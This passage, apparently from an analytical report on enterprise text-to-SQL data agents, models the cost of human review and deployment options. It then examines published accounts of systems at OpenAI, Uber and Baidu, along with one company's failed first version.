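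People needed about two minutes to repair a query on small public databases. Researchers do not seem to have timed reviews of real warehouse queries, so the 15-minute figure is an assumption. If there are 10,000 questions a month and each reviewer works 150 hours, reviewing only the held-back queries would take about one full-time person at 2 minutes per query, or seven at 15 minutes. Reviewing every query would take two people at 2 minutes, or 17 at 15 minutes.

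Reviewing only the held-back queries leaves the 98 released errors in place, however good the reviewers are. At a 60% catch rate, reviewers would also approve 69 of the 172 wrong queries in the held-back group. Compared with declining to answer, this would give users 69 more wrong answers and 238 more right ones. The model doesn't count the burden of leaving questions unanswered. If analysts wrote the 410 held-back queries by hand at 10 minutes each, that would take 68 hours.

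### When a review is worth its cost

A review prevents an error only if the query is wrong and the reviewer notices. If a share $e$ of the reviewed queries is wrong, review pays for itself when

$$L > \frac{t\,w}{60\,e\,r}.$$

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $15. About 42% of the held-back queries are wrong, so reviewing them is worthwhile if an undetected error costs more than about $60. For the released queries, 17% of which are wrong, the threshold is about $150. At 2 minutes per review, the thresholds fall to $8 and $20.

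The cheapest policy therefore depends on how much harm an error does. These totals use 15-minute reviews and leave out computing.

| Average cost of an undetected error | Answer everything | Review the 410 | Review all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | **$2,700** | $7,818 | $16,080 |
| $100 | $27,000 | **$22,830** | $25,800 |
| $1,000 | $270,000 | $172,950 | **$123,000** |

The catch rate may be lower for the released errors, since each has already passed three checks. That would make reviewing them less worthwhile than the table suggests.

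The cost of an error is the hardest figure to estimate. A wrong number that nobody uses costs nothing. In the health insurance case from Thoughtworks' *How data agents fail, and why it’s a context problem*, a clinical reviewer and an AI engineer took weeks to trace and fix the problem behind a wrong rate. At $60 an hour, one person's 40-hour week costs $2,400, not counting the cost of any decision that relied on the rate. An average across all questions hides such cases, so a company should estimate the cost separately for each use, such as casual exploration, budgets or reports to regulators.

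Catching each error costs more when the system is more accurate. If only 5% of queries are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, they have to read an average of 33 queries to catch one error, which costs $500 if each review takes 15 minutes. At that error rate, it makes more sense to choose queries for review by how much depends on the answer. Checking a random sample of 100 of the remaining queries to estimate their error rate would add 25 hours.

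The number of questions may also grow after launch. OpenAI reports that people using its internal research assistant ask more questions once asking takes only minutes. Review hours rise in proportion to the number of questions, so a company that budgets from its current number of analyst requests will probably budget too little.

### Computing and preparation

Computing costs vary about a hundredfold between a simple system and an agent that explores the data. *RASL* (2025), which describes a method for finding tables in very large databases, reports a cost of $1.85 per 100 BIRD questions, or about 2 cents each. That covers retrieval and the text sent to the model, but not the text the model writes or running the query. In the *Argo-Bench* tests, 9,869 runs cost $14,502 in model fees and $6,160 in BigQuery charges, an average of $2.09 per run, which is about the price of a two-minute review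 at $60 an hour.

Database charges can offset some of the savings from using a cheaper model. In those tests, BigQuery charges were proportionally higher for the cheaper models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash used 41% of its scans on tasks where it scored below 5 out of 100. Companies should therefore compare models by cost per correct answer, including database charges. Longer prompts do not guarantee better answers. In tests at Baidu by Lian and colleagues, the company's own system used about 4,700 prompt tokens per question, while a rival method with the same model used about 21,300 and gave far fewer useful answers.

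Preparing the data is separate work, which a company does before the first question and again when its tables change. Lian and colleagues had three analysts write views by hand for one small public database, which took about eight hours. Models did it in under two minutes. A text-to-SQL system then averaged 80.4% accuracy with the best set of model-written views and 78.1% with the analysts' views. The difference is small, and the database has few of the unwritten rules that make company data hard. Anthropic got worse results from model-written metric definitions on its own data, so the eight hours may be a better guide to the work involved than the two minutes.

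### Four ways to deploy

A company can limit both the cost of checking and the harm from errors by limiting what the system does.

| Use | Who checks | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid for analysts | The analyst, before using each query | On the company's own questions, analysts are at least as accurate with the tool as without it, and faster after counting checking time |
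| Answers limited to approved metrics | The metric's owner approves the definition, and the user confirms that it is the right one | The system picks the right metric and filters on real questions, and declines when no metric fits |
| Open questions with abstention | Automatic checks, then someone who reads SQL for held-back queries | Experts find an acceptable error rate in a random sample of released answers, in each department |
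| Unattended reports or actions | Nobody checks each result | A very low error rate in a large sample, automatic comparison with trusted totals, and a way to undo any action |

With a drafting aid, a qualified person remains responsible for every query, but checking the drafts can use up the time the tool saves. Johnson and colleagues estimate that writing a query at Uber takes about 10 minutes by hand and 3 with the company's tool. More than 7 minutes of further checking, such as a 15-minute review, would therefore make the tool slower than writing the query by hand.

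Limiting answers to approved metrics suits figures that many people ask for. Allowing open questions, and letting the system decline to answer some, handles a wider range of questions, but with the checks in the cost model, 17% of the released answers were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for exploring data when someone will confirm anything important, but it is too high for a figure that goes straight into a budget.

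Errors add up in unattended use. If each of the 20 figures in a report is independently right 99% of the time, the whole report is right 82% of the time. At 90% per figure, that falls to 12%. Google Cloud, which sells a tool for this purpose, writes that in many industries 90% accuracy is "simply insufficient for taking action".

For recurring reports, a company can avoid most of the checking by saving the query. One 15-minute review then covers a year of weekly runs, as long as the company rechecks the query when something it depends on changes. If the system writes a new query each time, the company needs evidence of the system's error rate instead. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more takes 299 checks that find no errors, or about 75 hours at 15 minutes each. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more takes 2,995 such checks, or about 749 hours. Both figures assume that the checkers catch every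 error. If they catch only 60% of errors, 299 checks that find none rule out only error rates above about 1.7%.

### What companies have published

OpenAI, Uber and Baidu have all described systems in daily use. Their accounts contain much more about adoption and time saved than about how often the answers are right.

| System | Use | Time saved | Accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal agent | About 4,000 people use the data platform it runs on (May 2026) | 2 to 4 hours per query, by the team's estimate | None |
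| OpenAI's commercial Data agent | Nearly all of OpenAI's product team uses data agents in the same product (September 2026) | None given | None |
| Uber's QueryGPT | About 300 daily users (2024) | 7 minutes per query, by the team's estimate | None |
| Uber's Finch | None given | None given | None |
| Baidu's CoeusBI | Thousands of daily users (2026) | 55.7% less time per query in a trial | 86.5% and 83.3% of answers judged useful in two tests |

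### OpenAI's internal agent

Xu and colleagues describe how OpenAI tests its agent. For each important metric or type of analysis, someone writes a question and a reference query. The test runs the agent's SQL and compares both the query and its result with the reference. A grading model turns the comparison into a score, allowing for harmless differences such as extra columns. These tests run continuously during development to detect drops in quality. Xu and colleagues do not report the number of questions, the share that pass or the grading model's own error rate.

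In live use, the agent can read only the tables that the person asking can read. It summarises its assumptions and links to the query results. Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that the agent can write only to a temporary area, which the team wipes periodically. Staff flag wrong answers for the team to investigate. The model also rates its own work after each task, and Tang called it "fairly good" at this. But in the tests described earlier, models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, so the rating needs testing before anyone relies on it.

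Tang called overconfidence "a really big problem". The agent often decided it had the right table and started the analysis without comparing alternatives. The team changed the prompt so the agent spends longer choosing tables, and says this improved results.

Two of the agent's defaults could also cause silent errors. If a user asks about business growth without giving dates and doesn't answer the agent's follow-up question, it may assume the last seven or 30 days. If the user can't access a table, the agent may use a different dataset that they can. A careful user could notice either choice in the list of assumptions, but someone who copies only the number would not.

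VentureBeat writes that thousands of employees use the agent every day, but the number Tang gave, over 4,000 of about 5,000 staff, counts everyone who uses any of the team's data tools. By May 2026 the agent ran on GPT-5.5 and covered 90,000 datasets, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*. That article attributes the agent's reliability to the groundwork done on the data. Code in a single repository produces every table, each table has a named owner, and data engineers guard against duplicate or unclear columns. A company without this groundwork should not expect the same results from the same model.

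### OpenAI's commercial agent

On September 10, 2026, OpenAI began selling a generalised version, the Data agent in ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), the agent takes metric definitions from a customer's semantic layers and dashboards, enforces the connected account's permissions, including row and column limits, and carries out the actions that a user approves. Administrators decide which data sources it can reach. These controls are sensible, but most govern access and actions rather than whether the SQL is correct. The metric definitions help only if the customer has already written them.

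Kerner (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that OpenAI published no accuracy benchmark with the launch. Arpan Shah, who manages the product area, told Kerner that OpenAI checks that the agent's results match those of its internal data tools. A match would show that the agent is about as good as those tools, but OpenAI has not published their accuracy either, so a buyer cannot tell from this how accurate the agent is.

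Shah also said that a year earlier only a very small fraction of OpenAI's data questions got an answer without someone stepping in, and that everyone there can now answer their own. OpenAI says over two-thirds of its go-to-market staff, which includes sales teams, analyse data this way. Both statements describe access to answers, and if nobody steps in, fewer people can notice a wrong one.

Even with a published benchmark, a buyer would still have to test the agent on its own reference set.

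### Uber

QueryGPT is a drafting aid that proposes tables for the user to confirm or correct, then writes SQL with an explanation. In September 2024, when Johnson and colleagues described it, Uber had released it to some operations and support teams. About 78% of users said it saved them time, but this is weak evidence that its queries were correct, because a user who accepts a wrong query also saves time. QueryGPT still sometimes invented tables and columns, and its developers were considering an extra checking step.

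Uber's whole data platform handles 1.2 million interactive queries a month, according to Johnson and colleagues. Ma and colleagues attribute that figure to Uber's text-to-SQL tool, QueryGPT, which seems to be a misreading. If each of QueryGPT's 300 daily users asked five questions on 20 days a month, that would be 30,000 queries, and checking them all at 2 minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Even at that scale, a central team at Uber could hardly review every query, so it makes sense for the users to do it.

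Finch, a later tool for Uber's finance staff, has tighter limits. According to Uber's *Unlocking Financial Insights with Finch* (2025), the tool queries curated tables that already combine commonly used figures, so its queries rarely need a join, the usual cause of double counting. Uber compares Finch's results with those of reference queries and reruns past questions before it changes a prompt or model.

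Uber considers Finch good enough for most finance teams' daily work but writes that it is "not 100% reliable". For senior executives, Uber planned a "Request validation" button that would send the question and answer to an expert to verify or correct. In the cost model, this reserves review for questions where $L$ is high. It works as long as executives recognise which figures matter, even if they can't tell which answers are wrong.

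### Baidu

CoeusBI has the most informative published results of the five systems. Lian and colleagues tested it on 171 stand-alone questions and 144 questions from conversations, all from Baidu's business. They compared each result with that of a reference query. Three database administrators then reviewed every mismatch, and the answer counted as useful if at least two of them judged that it met the user's intent. CoeusBI scored 86.5% on the stand-alone questions, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 91%, and 83.3% on the questions from conversations.

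This procedure could only raise the score, because nobody reviewed answers that matched the reference by accident. The tests also used the general model DeepSeek-V3, while Baidu's live system uses a smaller model trained in-house. The results therefore show what the design can do but do not directly measure the quality of the answers that Baidu's staff receive.

In live use, the system "expresses and executes" 95.3% of queries from start to finish, according to the paper. This counts all queries that run, whether or not they are right. The other 4.7% go to experts, who write correct queries that the team later uses to improve the system. Per 1,000 questions, experts would write 47 queries, which would take about 12 hours at 15 minutes each, far less than the 103 hours needed to review 410. Review takes less time at Baidu because only queries that visibly fail reach an expert. If 13.5% of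 live answers were not useful, as in the stand-alone test, and these included all 47 failures, about 88 unhelpful answers per 1,000 would still reach users.

Lian and colleagues describe a system that can misclassify a new question as a follow-up. It then reuses the previous question's table, where a column with the right name may mean something else, so the query can run and still return a wrong figure. The system makes this distinction correctly about 98% of the time, and it shows users which measures and categories it chose so that they can notice a mistake.

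Baidu also ran a three-week trial with 50 business analysts, randomly assigning half to use CoeusBI while the rest kept their old tools. The CoeusBI group finished queries in 55.7% less time on average. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of time saved than the estimates from OpenAI and Uber. But the researchers do not report how many answers were right in either group, so it is unclear whether the CoeusBI group made more mistakes.

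### Failures and withdrawals

There appears to be no detailed public account of a company withdrawing a text-to-SQL system because of wrong answers, or of how much money a wrong answer cost. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because wrong answers can go unnoticed and companies have little reason to publicise the ones they find.

InfoQ's *从AI取数到智能分析* (2026), the Chinese text of a talk by an engineer at an unnamed company, gives the clearest account of a text-to-SQL system whose first version failed. In 2024 the team saw systems score 85% to 91% on the Spider benchmark and built its own in less than a week, with a search index of about a million tables. It performed very badly once it went live. On a simplified internal test, only 50% to 60% of its queries were valid SQL, and fewer than 40% returned the right result. The test had just over 50 questions and bore little resemblance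 to real work, so the team would not have trusted a high score on it.

The company kept the project and rebuilt the system around more checking. Users now confirm the business area and the tables before the model writes any SQL, and they choose between definitions when several metrics could fit. For complex calculations, a compiler builds the query from metric definitions that data experts have approved. New definitions carry a "Beta" label while users try them, and their complaints go back to the experts. InfoQ compares the approach to training an intern, who needs continual correction.
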